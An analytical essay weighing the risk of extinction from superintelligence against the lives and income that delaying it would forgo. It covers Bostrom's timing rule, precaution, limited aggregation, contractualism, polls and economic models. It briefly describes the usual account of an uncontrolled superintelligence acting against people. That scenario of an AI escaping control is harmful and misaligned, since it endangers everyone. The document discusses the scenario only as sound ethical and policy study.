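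Bostrom also suggested that killing people chosen at random may differ morally from allowing technology to advance, even if the numbers are the same. A regulator who decides not to intervene could appeal to that difference more easily than a developer could, because the developer would be building the system that kills people.

He also replied that some people object to unequal outcomes as well as unequal chances. A lottery that kills 97 per cent of people and gives the rest 1,400 years is extremely unequal. But a catastrophe avoids that inequality only by killing the other 3 per cent too, which is not a reason to prefer it.

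The objection shows that increasing everyone's life expectancy isn't enough to justify killing them. Each person stands to gain before the lottery, which is roughly what makes someone an expected beneficiary in McMahan's sense. If the lottery is still wrong, the developer needs something more, such as people's agreement or a much larger gain. The objection doesn't show that every risk is wrong, since people often accept small chances of death for good reasons.

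### Without a cure for ageing

The prospect of a cure for ageing matters much more when waiting is an option than under the simple rule, which tolerates a 33 per cent risk for just 20 extra years of life. If safety progress cuts the risk by 10 per cent a year, Bostrom's timing formula sets the launch threshold at a risk of 18.6 per cent when success would raise life expectancy to 1,400 years, but 6.4 per cent when it would raise it only to 60. For a starting risk of 20 per cent, this lengthens the best delay from eight months to nearly 11 years. With a starting risk of 50 per cent and progress of 1 per cent a year, the best delay goes from zero to 74 years.

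The calculation also assumes that everyone gets the treatment. One reader asked what would happen if only 3,000 billionaires got it. Their extra centuries would raise the world's average life expectancy by less than five hours, and the break-even risk would fall to about one in 80,000. This case is extreme, and cheap drugs could spread widely, but a global catastrophe would also threaten the people who would wait longest for the medicine.

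An advocate of speed could answer that superintelligence would bring other large benefits, including protection against war and engineered pandemics. Bostrom calls 1,400 years conservative because it doesn't count progress against accidents and infections. He also notes that a badly designed superintelligence might not kill everyone, so an even higher chance of failure could be tolerable. Some of his readers thought he should have considered that people might survive in conditions worse than death.

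Bostrom accepts that narrower AI systems, or medical research without them, could produce treatments for ageing before anyone launches superintelligence. He says that if we became confident that the rate of age-related decline would drop by 90 per cent within five years, it might make sense to wait 50 years for superintelligence, because the wait would carry about the same risk of death as less than ten years does now. He thinks a large fall in death rates is unlikely to come quickly, since new treatments need long trials and take time to reach most of the world.

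A reader complained that he never estimates how likely such treatments are, although he models the pace of safety research in detail. The complaint seems right. If narrower systems could deliver most of the medicine, a developer could cite only the lives that superintelligence would save and that the narrower systems would miss or reach too late.

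## The case that forgone gains cannot justify imposing a risk of catastrophe

Bostrom weighs the deaths that AI might cause against the deaths it might prevent. Critics could dispute his numbers, or they could accept that delay would lead to deaths and still deny that this justifies endangering everyone. Some appeal to precaution, and others to the people who might live in the future. Another objection is that no number of small gains can outweigh a death. People may also have a complaint if someone risks their lives without asking them. A reader could accept any one of these arguments and reject the rest.

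### Precaution

Under precautionary principles, people should guard against serious harm before they have proof that it will happen. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* gives the example of asbestos. It took a long time to prove that asbestos caused lung disease, and by then it was often too late to prevent the damage.

One strict version is a rule called *maximin*, which picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Maximin doesn't need probabilities, which makes it attractive for AI, where the risks in Bostrom's tables are assumptions. But as a general rule, it is far too cautious. Suppose that, depending on luck, one option gives you 7 or 6 units of well-being and another gives you 15 or 5. Maximin picks the first, which gives up a possible gain of eight units to avoid a possible loss of one.

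The philosopher Stephen Gardiner therefore restricts maximin to cases that meet four conditions, which he takes from John Rawls:

- Nobody knows how likely the outcomes are, or the estimates are very insecure.
- The people deciding care relatively little about gains above the minimum that the cautious option guarantees.
- The options that maximin rejects could have unacceptable outcomes.
- Those outcomes are realistic, not fanciful.

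For example, a homeowner buys insurance to rule out a loss she could not bear, and she will hardly miss the premium.

An AI catastrophe would clearly be unacceptable, and the estimates of its probability are insecure. Gardiner's condition about gains, that people care little about what they would forgo, is harder to meet. Gardiner (2004) discusses a similar condition for climate change, without naming it, when he quotes the economist Thomas Schelling on the cost of cutting emissions. Schelling says that if the cuts permanently reduced American output by 2 per cent, people would reach double their present income in 2062 instead of 2060. Few of them would notice. If slowing AI down cost people in rich countries no more than that, Gardiner's condition would be easy to meet.

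If a two-year delay moves a cure from 2060 to 2062, a patient who will die of the disease in 2061 won't live to receive it. She can hardly care little about the cure, as Gardiner's condition requires. The condition also requires that the minimum guaranteed by the cautious option be acceptable, and for her that minimum is death. So lost cures don't meet the condition for the people who need them.

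Someone could reply that no number of cures makes up for extinction. The economist Jonathan Aldred interprets Gardiner's condition to mean roughly that some outcomes are so bad that no gain can outweigh them. This reply would rescue the argument, but it needs support. Everyone now alive will die eventually without new medicine, so anyone who makes it has to explain why it would be so much worse for them all to die at once. Part of the answer is that they would die sooner, but Bostrom's figures already include that. The rest presumably concerns the people who would come after them.

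Maximin also favors the cautious option only if that option has a better worst case. If another danger humanity would face while waiting, such as an engineered pandemic, could realistically kill everyone, then fast and slow development have the same worst outcome, and maximin doesn't favor either. Arguing that a pandemic is much less likely than AI to kill everyone doesn't break the tie, because maximin is supposed to work without probabilities.

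Another cautious rule, *minimax regret*, does give weight to forgone benefits. An option's regret is how much better the best alternative could have turned out, and the rule is to choose the option whose maximum regret is smallest. The table applies both rules to Bostrom's simplest case, a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. The figures are years of life for an average person.

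| | If a launch would succeed | If a launch would kill everyone | Worst outcome | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launch | 1,400 | 0 | 0 | 40 |
| Never launch | 40 | 40 | 40 | 1,360 |

Maximin forbids the launch and minimax regret recommends it. If success would add only 20 years, the largest regret from never launching would be 20, and both rules would forbid the launch. The economists Anthony Chisholm and Harry Clarke prefer minimax regret as a principle of precaution because it counts forgone benefits. Sven Ove Hansson replies that precaution means avoiding the worst outcome, as maximin does. Hansson's view seems closer to the ordinary meaning of the word. With two options and two scenarios, minimax regret gives the same answer as treating the scenarios as equally likely, and few people would call it cautious to risk everyone's life at even odds.

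*There is no core to precaution* argues against Gardiner that no single decision rule captures precaution. The disagreement in the table fits that criticism. But a person can take the worst case seriously without adopting either rule. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* distinguishes two reasons for doing so. One is that when we can't assign precise probabilities, we should act as if the odds were unfavourable. The other is that we should give worse outcomes extra weight even when we know the odds.

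The first of these reasons partly supports delay, because someone who is pessimistic about unknown odds should also doubt that superintelligence would cure ageing. But they should also be pessimistic about what might happen during the delay. The second reason gives a catastrophe more weight, but lost cures still count, so a large enough chance of saving lives could outweigh the risk of catastrophe.

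### Shue's test of excessive cost

In *Deadly Delays, Saving Opportunities*, Shue proposes a test for climate policy. He thinks people must act to prevent a possible loss, even if nobody can calculate its probability, when it meets three conditions. The loss must be massive. It must also be significantly likely, which we can tell if we understand the mechanism that would cause it and can see the conditions for that mechanism falling into place. And preventing it must not cost too much.

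The requirement about mechanisms, which Shue calls the "anti-paranoia requirement" according to the philosopher Hopster, excludes far-fetched dangers, such as all the oxygen on Earth bursting into flame. Climate change satisfies this requirement more easily than AI does. Physicists understand how greenhouse gases trap heat and can measure their concentration in the air. In the usual account of an AI catastrophe, developers build a system more capable than people without being able to control its aims, and it then acts against them. Systems are certainly becoming more capable, but nobody has a measurement comparable to the concentration of carbon dioxide, and researchers disagree about how likely the later steps are. People who accept Shue's test could therefore reasonably disagree about whether AI passes this part of it.

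Shue assesses cost in two ways. First, he compares it with the possible loss, so a cost that would be excessive for preventing one more hurricane a year might be reasonable for saving dozens of coastal cities. Second, he asks what else the resources could do. If fighting climate change used up money needed to stop 18 million people from starving every year, he thinks we should feed them instead.

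With that example in mind, the test counts against Bostrom much less than it first appears to. If faster AI development would prevent tens of millions of deaths a year, then slowing it down looks like an excessive sacrifice for the same reason. Giving up luxuries would not be excessive, since Shue thinks people should give up frivolous uses of fossil fuels to avoid harming others.

Defenders of delay have two good replies. First, food reliably prevents starvation, whereas nobody knows whether superintelligence would cure the diseases in question, or when. Second, Shue points out that a rich society can both save the climate and feed the hungry. It could likewise slow down superintelligence while spending more on medicine, which would reduce the number of lives lost to delay, though not necessarily to zero. Shue's test therefore easily rules out lost income as an excuse for endangering people,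 but it can rule out lost cures only with an estimate of how many there would be.

### The people who might live later

An AI catastrophe could prevent an enormous number of people from ever existing. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) begins by estimating how many potential lives are lost when humanity delays settling space. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, has about 10¹³ stars. If each could support ten billion people, every second of delay means losing more than ten trillion potential lives. Someone who wants to maximise total well-being would therefore seem to have an overwhelming reason to speed up technological development.

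Bostrom draws the opposite conclusion. Galaxies last for billions of years, so even a long delay loses only a small fraction of the time available, while extinction loses all of it. If the future could last a billion years, cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would gain 1 per cent of that time in expectation, or 10 million years. A delay would have to be at least that long to cancel out the benefit. Since the real figure is billions of years, Bostrom says the one-point cut is worth a delay of over 10 million years.

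On this view, the waits in Bostrom's 2026 paper are far too short. A launch at a risk of 18.6 per cent would be unacceptable if another century of research could lower the risk at all. But the argument doesn't support every kind of delay. Bostrom defines an *existential risk* as one that would either wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically limit its potential. If humanity could never settle the stars without advanced AI, a permanent ban would itself be an existential catastrophe. A pause that lowered the risk of extinction by one percentage point, but had a two per cent chance of becoming permanent, would then do more harm than good.

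The same arithmetic also has consequences that are hard to accept. If the future could last a billion years, a one-year delay is worthwhile as long as it lowers the risk by more than one in a billion. A reduction that small would save, in expectation, about eight of the eight billion people now alive. If AI would otherwise have prevented all deaths, about 62 million people would die because of the delay. It would be hard to justify this to them, since the delay would be mainly for the sake of people who might never exist.

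Giving possible people less weight makes little difference. With ten billion people around each star, living for about a century each, there would be roughly 10³⁰ lives in a billion years. A one-in-a-billion chance of saving that future is worth 10²¹ lives. Even if each possible life counted for only a trillionth of an actual one, that would still be a billion lives, far more than 62 million. Some people will conclude that even a modest concern for future people settles the question, while others will suspect that something is wrong with multiplying tiny probabilities by astronomical numbers.

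The calculation depends on the impersonal perspective, which treats the failure to create a happy person as a loss. Bostrom recognises this and also considers the person-affecting perspective, from which extinction in 2003 would have cost six billion people an average of about 40 years of life each. He calls that a large disaster, but one comparable to poverty and disease, so preventing it would be very important but would not take priority over everything else. He adds that if some people now alive might live to enjoy the technology of a far richer civilisation, they have a strong reason to want it soon. Someone who takes the person-affecting perspective therefore has to weigh the risk of people dying of old age against the risk of their dying in a catastrophe, as Bostrom tried to do 23 years later.

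Appeals to future people also fit poorly with restrictive views of which benefits count. The lives that extinction would prevent are, in a sense, forgone benefits, and no one exists who is deprived of them. Eberle counts only goods to which people have a right, and it is hard to see how someone who never exists could have a right to be created. So an opponent of fast development who dismisses higher incomes because nobody is entitled to them may not be able to count 10³⁰ possible lives either.

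Even if we ignore possible people, extinction may still be worse than eight billion separate deaths, because many actual people care about their grandchildren, their country or the survival of things that others have spent centuries building. These concerns support a longer wait than Bostrom's basic model does, but nothing close to 10 million years.

### Why small gains may not add up

Higher incomes are easier to exclude than cures, and philosophers who study how to add up benefits have a principled way to exclude them. In the best-known case, from T. M. Scanlon, Jones has had an accident in the transmitter room of a television station and is getting extremely painful electric shocks. A rescuer can help him at once only by interrupting the broadcast of a World Cup match for 15 minutes. If the rescuer waits until the match is over, Jones will suffer for another hour. Surely the rescuer should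 help him now, however many people are watching.

Anyone who simply adds up well-being has to disagree if the audience is large enough. The philosopher Hart points out that this holds even if each viewer suffers only a fleeting itch. The obvious alternative, never adding up different people's interests, would rule out saving a thousand people from paralysis rather than one person from death, which many people think one should do.

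Voorhoeve (2014), in *How should we aggregate competing claims?*, defends a rule that lies between these extremes. *On Limited Aggregation* sets it out in steps:

1. Everyone whose well-being is at stake has a claim to help.
2. A claim is stronger the more the person would gain from help, and the worse off she would be without it.
3. A claim is relevant only if it is strong enough compared with the strongest claim that competes with it.
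4. One should satisfy the greatest total of relevant claims, weighted by their strength.

In Scanlon's case, a viewer's claim to 15 minutes of football is too weak to be relevant, so even a billion such claims count for nothing. Being bedridden for life is bad enough to be relevant to a death, so enough people facing it can outweigh one person who would die.

*Limited Aggregation's Non-Fatal Non-Dilemma* attributes to Voorhoeve a test for which claims are strong enough to count against a stronger one. A claim is irrelevant if the person who has it could not permissibly put it ahead of the stronger claim. A woman may not save her own finger rather than a stranger's life, so a lost finger is irrelevant to a death. She may perhaps save herself from lifelong paralysis instead of saving the stranger, so paralysis may be relevant.

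The next table applies the rule to what people might lose if AI development slowed down. The middle rows are a matter of judgement.

| What a person loses through delay | Does it count against another person's death? |
|---|---|
| A slightly higher income in a rich country | No |
| A cure for hay fever | No |
| Income that would keep her family from going hungry | Probably |
| Treatment that would prevent her from being bedridden for life | Yes |
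| A cure for a fatal disease | Yes |

The rule therefore blocks the argument that a modest rise in income, multiplied by eight billion people, can outweigh a great many deaths. In the earlier example of a system that prevents pandemics, if the unrelated cures counted for slightly less than half, higher incomes could justify going ahead on the permissive view. Under Voorhoeve's rule, small gains in income could not justify this, so the developer would have to wait. But the rule does not exclude the cures themselves, because dying of cancer is as bad as dying in an AI catastrophe. Both kinds of death count in full, and the number of each matters.

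People's attitudes to charity raise a difficulty for the way Voorhoeve identifies irrelevant claims. Many people keep $4,000 that could have saved a life in a poor country, and don't think they have done anything wrong. If they are right, a person may seemingly put a gain of $4,000 ahead of a stranger's life, which would make that gain relevant. One could reply that they are wrong. A better reply may be that Voorhoeve's rule is about whom to help. Hardly anyone thinks she may *kill* a stranger for $4,000, and a developer who causes a catastrophe does more than fail to help.

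The rule is harder to apply to risks. Suppose that faster development would raise everyone's income by $7,000 a year and give each person an extra one-in-100,000 chance of dying. Most people would gladly take that bet, because they accept similar risks for much less when they drive to a restaurant. But among eight billion people, we would expect about 80,000 to die. If we compare each of those deaths with $7,000, the money is irrelevant and the risk is forbidden. By the same reasoning, society would have to forbid most driving. If we instead compare $7,000 with each person's tiny chance of death, the money is relevant, and small gains in income can help justify the danger.

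Limited aggregation thus excludes higher incomes easily only when the risk to each person is large. A 1 per cent chance of death is a thousand times the risk in this example, and far fewer people would accept it for $7,000. Whether to judge a risky policy by each person's prospects or by what eventually happens to its victims is also central to the question of consent.

### Risks that other people choose for us

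A patient may accept the risk of surgery for himself, but a developer of superintelligence would be accepting a risk for everyone. Shue similarly argues that it can be reasonable to climb a dangerous mountain but not to make other people climb it. He thinks imposing a danger is an especially serious wrong when the people exposed to it did nothing to cause the problem and cannot defend themselves against it. Most of the people an AI catastrophe would kill are in that position.

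No developer could obtain the consent of eight billion people, many of whom are too young to give it. But if everyone's consent were always necessary, nobody could build a chemical plant or fly a plane over a city, so there must be another way to justify imposing at least ordinary risks. *Contractualism*, Scanlon's moral theory, holds that an act is wrong if every principle permitting it is one that somebody could reasonably reject. It considers each person's objection separately, so many weak objections can't combine to defeat a strong one.

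In *Contractualism and social risk*, Frick (2015) uses this theory to explain how a gamble with other people's lives can be permissible. Imagine that a virus will kill a million children unless they get one of two vaccines. One vaccine will certainly save them all but leave each with a paralysed leg. The other gives each child a 99.9 per cent chance of complete recovery and a 0.1 per cent chance of death. About 1,000 children will die if everyone gets the second vaccine. Frick still thinks it is the right choice, because it is the better option for every child before anyone knows who will die. A doctor could justify it to each child's parents by pointing to that child's own prospects, without mentioning the benefit to anyone else.

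*On Ex Ante Contractualism* describes the general view as holding that we should satisfy the strongest individual claim, where claims depend on what each person can expect from a policy in advance. An advocate of fast AI development could argue that, on this view, if launching superintelligence raised everyone's life expectancy, no one could complain that her interests had been sacrificed to other people's.

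That defence works only if the launch is in everyone's interest. The next table shows how much a launch changes each person's expected years of life, assuming that a successful launch adds 20 years for anyone who gets the new treatments and a failed launch kills everyone.

| Person | Years left without a launch | Change at 10% risk | Change at 25% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80-year-old who gets treatment | 8 | +17.2 | +13 |
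| 40-year-old who gets treatment | 40 | +14 | +5 |
| Child who gets treatment | 70 | +11 | −2.5 |
| Poor 40-year-old who does not | 30 | −3 | −7.5 |

At a 10 per cent risk, everyone who gets the treatment is better off, including the child. The poor 40-year-old is worse off because she faces the same danger and gets no treatment. A developer could answer her complaint by guaranteeing treatment to everybody, but a private company would find it hard to keep that promise in every country. At a 25 per cent risk, the child has a complaint too, and changing who gets the treatment would not remove it.

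Contractualists then have to compare complaints. If all that matters is how many years each person stands to gain or lose, the 80-year-old has the strongest claim in both columns, even if she is the only old person in the world and everyone else is a child. It seems absurd that one person's prospects should decide the matter against billions, but a theory that never adds up claims has trouble avoiding this result.

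The best response is probably that years of life aren't all that matters. The child can object to someone endangering her, and that is normally a stronger claim than the old woman's, which is only a request for help. The child also has nearly all of her life ahead of her. This response seems right, but it gives the child something close to a veto and no longer justifies the gamble by showing that the gamble is good for each person.

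Frick's approach also makes it hard to distinguish a risk of killing some people from a risk of killing everyone. A launch with a one-in-1,000 chance of killing all of humanity gives each person the same chance of dying as a launch that is certain to kill eight million people at random. If we looked only at individual prospects, we would have to treat the two launches alike, just as Bostrom's simple rule treats a lottery that kills 97 per cent of people like a 97 per cent chance of extinction.

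*On Ex Ante Contractualism* argues that judging by prospects has implications contractualists would find very hard to accept, and that they should judge by what actually happens to people instead. That standard would rule out the lottery more easily, since eight million victims would each have lost their lives. But it might make the gamble with extinction easier to justify, because there would probably be no victims. So neither version of contractualism explains why many people regard extinction as the worse of the two.

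Another difference between an AI catastrophe and ordinary risks is compensation. Driving is acceptable partly because injured people can get medical care and money from those who injured them. After a catastrophe that killed everyone, nobody would be left to pay or receive compensation. A developer could compensate people in advance, for example by sharing its profits, but that would be worth little to someone who thinks the risk is high.

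Lastly, a gamble can be in someone's interest even if she hasn't consented to it. A surgeon may not operate on a competent adult who refuses, even if the operation would add years to her life. Frick's reasoning could show that people have good reason to agree to a launch, but they might still refuse.

### Whether people accept the gamble

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, asked for something like public consent in its Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025. The statement calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and until there is "strong public buy-in". The signatories included the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and the right-wing strategist Steve Bannon, according to Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*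 (2025). The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* put their number at over 50,000.

Treating public support as a separate condition fits the argument about consent, since the condition would apply even if scientists thought superintelligence was safe. A petition shows only what its signers think, but the institute also commissioned a poll of Americans. As Hardin reports in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (2026), 64 per cent said that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe and controllable, and only 5 per cent supported the present lack of regulation. The institute's president overstated this result by concluding that 95 per cent of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence, since someone can want more regulation, or have no opinion, without opposing a race.

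Pollsters with less of a stake in the answer have found similar attitudes. Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports a September 2026 survey by AP-NORC, a research centre run by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago. In that survey, 64 per cent of American adults said AI was developing too quickly, 8 per cent said too slowly, and about a quarter thought the pace was right. The Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) had found in February that 63 per cent thought it was too fast and 2 per cent too slow.

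These questions leave out what people would give up. The Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) came closer, finding that 86 per cent of Americans would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. Thirty per cent wanted American companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and another 47 per cent wanted them to slow down. The same people might answer differently if told that slowing down would delay a cure for cancer. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it, and are optimistic about its scientific benefits.

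In a 2026 YouGov survey, adults under 45 were slightly more likely than older adults to think AI was advancing at about the right pace (28 per cent compared with 18 per cent). Most people of all ages thought it was moving too quickly. If people judged the pace of AI by their own life expectancy, older people should be the most eager for speed. Perhaps they don't expect AI to extend their lives, or they care more about what happens to everyone else. The difference between rich and poor is closer to what we would expect from the table of expected years. Quinnipiac University Poll (2025) found that Americans with lower incomes tended to see AI as a threat and those with higher incomes as a benefit, though probably more because of jobs than medicine.

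The pollsters never asked whether people would accept, say, a 10 per cent chance of extinction for a 90 per cent chance of living much longer. They also surveyed only Americans, while the danger is global. So the polls can't show that the gamble is wrong, or even that people would refuse it after thinking it over. But a developer who claims that the public has accepted the risk, or would accept it if asked, has very little evidence for that claim.

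The 8 per cent who think AI is developing too slowly may include people dying of diseases it might cure, and they haven't consented to a delay either. If consent mattered equally on both sides, its absence would count as much against delay as against development. The usual reply is that people need our permission to endanger us, but not to refuse to endanger others for our benefit. This is a good answer when a developer chooses to wait, but it is less complete when a government forces the developer to wait, because the government then owes the patients a justification, as does the gunman who stops the surgeon.

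## How economic models trade growth and longer life against extinction

A government that delays AI has to weigh the safety it gains against the treatments and income its citizens lose. Bostrom's basic rule can account for the treatments because it measures both gains and losses in years of life. Income is harder to include because comparing dollars with deaths requires an exchange rate. Economists usually infer one from everyday choices about risk, such as how much extra pay people want for dangerous jobs.

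In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the economist Charles Jones (2023) used such a rate to ask what risk of extinction would be worth taking for faster growth. A typical American figure for the value of a life is about $10 million, which he converts to $250,000 per year of life by assuming a 40-year-old with 40 years left. Average consumption is about $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth roughly six years of consumption.

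### How much risk extra income could justify

Economists use *utility* to mean the benefit people get from what they consume. An extra $1,000 does more for a poor person than for a rich one, and the parameter γ (gamma) measures how quickly this benefit shrinks as people get richer. If γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of utility, no matter how rich people already are. If γ is 2, each doubling adds only half as much as the one before, so utility approaches a ceiling.

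For a simple example, set today's consumption at 1 and the utility of being dead at 0. A year of life at today's consumption then has a utility of 6, and a year at consumption c has a utility of

6 + ln c, if γ is 1

7 − 1 ÷ c, if γ is 2.

Suppose AI would permanently raise everyone's consumption from 1 to c, but with a one-time chance δ of killing everybody first. The gamble raises expected utility if (1 − δ) × utility at c is more than 6, or

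δ < 1 − 6 ÷ (utility at c).

This is Bostrom's rule with utility in place of years. When γ is 1, a tenfold rise in consumption raises utility from 6 to 8.3, and the largest acceptable risk is 28 per cent. When γ is 2, utility rises only to 6.9, and the limit is 13 per cent.

| Rise in consumption | Largest acceptable risk, γ = 1 | Largest acceptable risk, γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 10.4% | 7.7% |
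| Tenfold | 27.7% | 13.0% |
| Hundredfold | 43.4% | 14.2% |
| Infinite | Anything below 100% | 14.3% |

When γ is 2, someone who has become ten times richer gains almost nothing from further wealth, so infinite wealth justifies hardly more risk than a tenfold increase does. When γ is 1, infinite wealth would justify any risk short of certain extinction. Jones finds that implication unappealing and notes that much of economics uses higher values of γ.

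The simple example exaggerates the gain from AI, because people would also get richer without it. Jones assumes that consumption would grow by 2 per cent a year anyway, which halves the last figure in the table above to 7.1 per cent. The table below shows his own cutoffs. In the bottom two rows, AI is also assumed to halve the yearly death rate from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent, which would raise life expectancy from 100 years to 200.

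| What AI delivers if it doesn't kill everyone | γ = 1.01 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of 10% a year | 35% | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| Infinite consumption at once | 93.4% | 7.1% | 2.6% |
| Growth of 10% a year and half the death rate | 57.2% | 29.0% | 26.5% |
| Infinite consumption and half the death rate | 95.1% | 30.4% | 26.9% |

Jones also considers a danger that builds up for as long as people use AI. Suppose each year of use raises consumption by 10 per cent and carries a 1 per cent risk of extinction. If a year of life is worth six years of consumption, that risk is equivalent to losing 6 per cent of consumption, which is less than the gain. But life becomes more valuable as people get richer, and they should stop using AI once a year of life is worth ten years of consumption. When γ is 1, this takes 40 years, by which time people are 55 times richer and have run a 33 per cent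 risk of extinction in total. When γ is 2, they should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57 per cent richer and have run a total risk of 4 per cent.

A yearly risk of 2 per cent is equivalent to losing 12 per cent of consumption, so the average American should never take the gamble. Someone living on half as much could reasonably take it, because with γ at 2, a year of that person's life is worth only two and a half years of their consumption. For them, the same risk is equivalent to losing 5 per cent of consumption, which is less than the 10 per cent gain. In the model, poorer people therefore have more reason to gamble, provided that the extra income reaches them.

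### Why longer life justifies more risk

Halving the death rate raises the cutoff from 4.9 to 29 per cent when γ is 2, and from 1.9 to 26.5 per cent when γ is 3. Jones explains that extinction and longer life are "in the same units". In his model, a second century of life is as good as the first, apart from a discount for coming later, whereas a second car is worth less than the first.

Most of the acceptable risk in Jones's model comes from longer life alone. Jones discounts each future year by 1 per cent, on top of the 1 per cent annual chance of dying. Ignoring growth, a life with those rates is worth 1 ÷ 0.02, or 50 discounted years. If the death rate halves, it is worth 1 ÷ 0.015, or about 67. The acceptable risk is then 1 − 50 ÷ 67, or 25 per cent, for any value of γ. Faster growth adds only a few percentage points. So if AI would double the human lifespan, it hardly matters for this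 calculation whether Hurka is right to exclude economic gains. But if AI would only raise incomes, excluding those gains removes the whole case for taking the risk.

Caring more about the future lowers the acceptable extinction risk if AI only raises consumption, but increases it if AI also lengthens life. When Jones lowers the discount rate, the cutoff for infinite consumption falls from 7.1 to 3.1 per cent with γ at 2, because extinction would destroy a more valuable future. If AI also halves the death rate, the same change raises the cutoff from 30 to 91 per cent. The 91 per cent figure depends on Jones's assumption that the birth rate stays fixed, so that a lower death rate makes the population grow faster forever. He replies that the assumption isn't crucial, because doubling the lifespan could justify a risk of up to 50 per cent even if the same number of people were born each year.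 That is still a very large risk, but it is far enough below 91 per cent to show that much of the original result came from the growing population.

The claim that the units are the same can also be challenged. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Paradox of Doom*, agree that a purely selfish person has no reason to distinguish between dying alone and dying with everyone else. But children can carry on a family after one member dies, though not after extinction. In their model of a family line whose births exactly replace its deaths, the individual death rate drops out and only the risk of extinction remains. It seems to follow that doubling everyone's lifespan would not benefit such a family if births fell to match, so it could not justify any risk.

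Few people care only about themselves or only about their family line. Most would probably accept some extra risk for a second century of life, but less than Jones's cutoffs allow. Jones notes that many people regard a 10 per cent chance of extinction as worse than the death of 10 per cent of the population, and that accounting for this could lower the cutoffs.

### Two revisions that point in opposite directions

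Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, find that society should accept far less risk for growth than Jones's figures suggest. In their April 2026 revision, they assume that AI raises growth from 1.75 to 30 per cent a year and that people discount the future at 3 per cent. The acceptable risk of immediate extinction is then 45 per cent if γ is 1, 0.28 per cent if it is 1.5, and about 0.001 per cent if it is 2. They consider values of γ above 1 the most realistic.

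The low figures depend on how much the model assumes people value being alive. Jones chooses his utility function so that a year of life is worth six years of consumption. Growiec and Prettner instead set utility to zero at a subsistence minimum, and their cutoffs are consistent with a starting level of consumption about 47,000 times that minimum. This implies that a year of life is worth about 430 years of consumption when γ is 1.5, and about 47,000 when it is 2. Nobody behaves as if a year of life were worth that much. Their work supports Jones's conclusion that the acceptable risk falls sharply once γ exceeds 1, but his figures are a better guide to how far it falls.

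The other revision concerns whether refusing to develop AI is safe. In Jones's model, people who never use AI face no risk of extinction. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, instead suppose that dangerous technologies already exist and that a society that stopped advancing would still face them. Faster progress in every area then shortens the time spent at each dangerous stage. It also makes people richer and so willing to give up more for safety. The 2025 version of the paper concludes that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically above zero and may be high.

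This argument is a good objection to stopping all technological progress. It applies less clearly to slowing advanced AI, because it concerns progress in every sector at once, including safety. Trammell and Aschenbrenner also allow that acceleration can raise the total risk if policy fails badly enough or if the speed itself is dangerous. Both conditions could hold in a race to build AI before anyone knows how to control it.

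### When waiting brings information

Jones's planner knows the odds and decides once, whereas *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman 2024) models a society that doesn't know whether a new technology is dangerous but can find out. In the model, each sector of the economy can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new one may turn out to have disastrous uses, and some sectors that have adopted it will then be unable to switch back.

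In their example, the chance that a disaster is coming starts at 20 per cent. If one is coming, it takes 20 years to arrive on average. Each year without a disaster is mild evidence that none is coming, so by Bayes' rule the probability falls to about 8 per cent after 20 such years and 3 per cent after 40. Society should adopt the technology first where it could do least damage, and elsewhere only as confidence grows that no disaster is coming. If the technology would improve output by 2.6 per cent a year, full adoption should take about 40 years.

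In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, a faster-improving technology can justify slower adoption. If the technology would improve output by 3.8 per cent a year, full adoption should take almost 60 years. The model assumes that a more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong, so faster improvement increases the possible damage. It also makes the distant future so valuable that a short delay loses little by comparison. Faster improvement favours slower adoption only where a disaster would do more harm than the technology does good. Where the possible damage is small, it favours faster adoption.

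This caution makes sense because society can adopt AI later but may not be able to undo adoption. In the model, people care only about the average outcome, so the caution doesn't depend on a dislike of risk. Private firms would adopt too quickly, since they bear only part of the damage. They might even adopt in the wrong order. For example, AI that floods social media with disinformation could be profitable for the platforms and terrible for democracy.

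Adopting AI sector by sector resembles narrower development. If medical research were among the safer uses of AI, society could get many of the cures early while holding back AI in other sectors. But AI that can design medicines might also help someone design a pathogen, so medicine may not be among the safer sectors.

The model fits extinction less well than disinformation or cyberattacks, because after extinction nobody is left to switch back. It also assumes that society learns equally fast however little it uses the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman accept that early use might teach people more, which could justify experiments in a few sectors. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) includes learning both from using a technology and from waiting, and still finds a reason for restraint, because going slowly now keeps open the option of halting later. But it also argues that the 2023 call to pause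 giant AI experiments now looks premature, because continued scaling taught people a great deal about AI's benefits and dangers.

### When safety costs money rather than lives

Jones's later work suggests that he takes extinction risk seriously, despite the large cutoffs for longer life. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025), he considers how much money people should give up to make AI safer, assuming that someone will build it. He starts from the same $10 million value of life, so removing a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year of American GDP per head. For comparison, the United States gave up about 4 per cent of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic, when the risk of death was about 0.3 per cent.

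How much to spend on safety also depends on how much risk the spending removes. In Jones's main example, the risk of extinction over ten years is 1 per cent. Safety work could remove at most half of that risk, and spending a full year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. The best plan is to spend 15.8 per cent of GDP every year for the decade. If the initial risk is 0.5 per cent, the best amount falls to 8.3 per cent.

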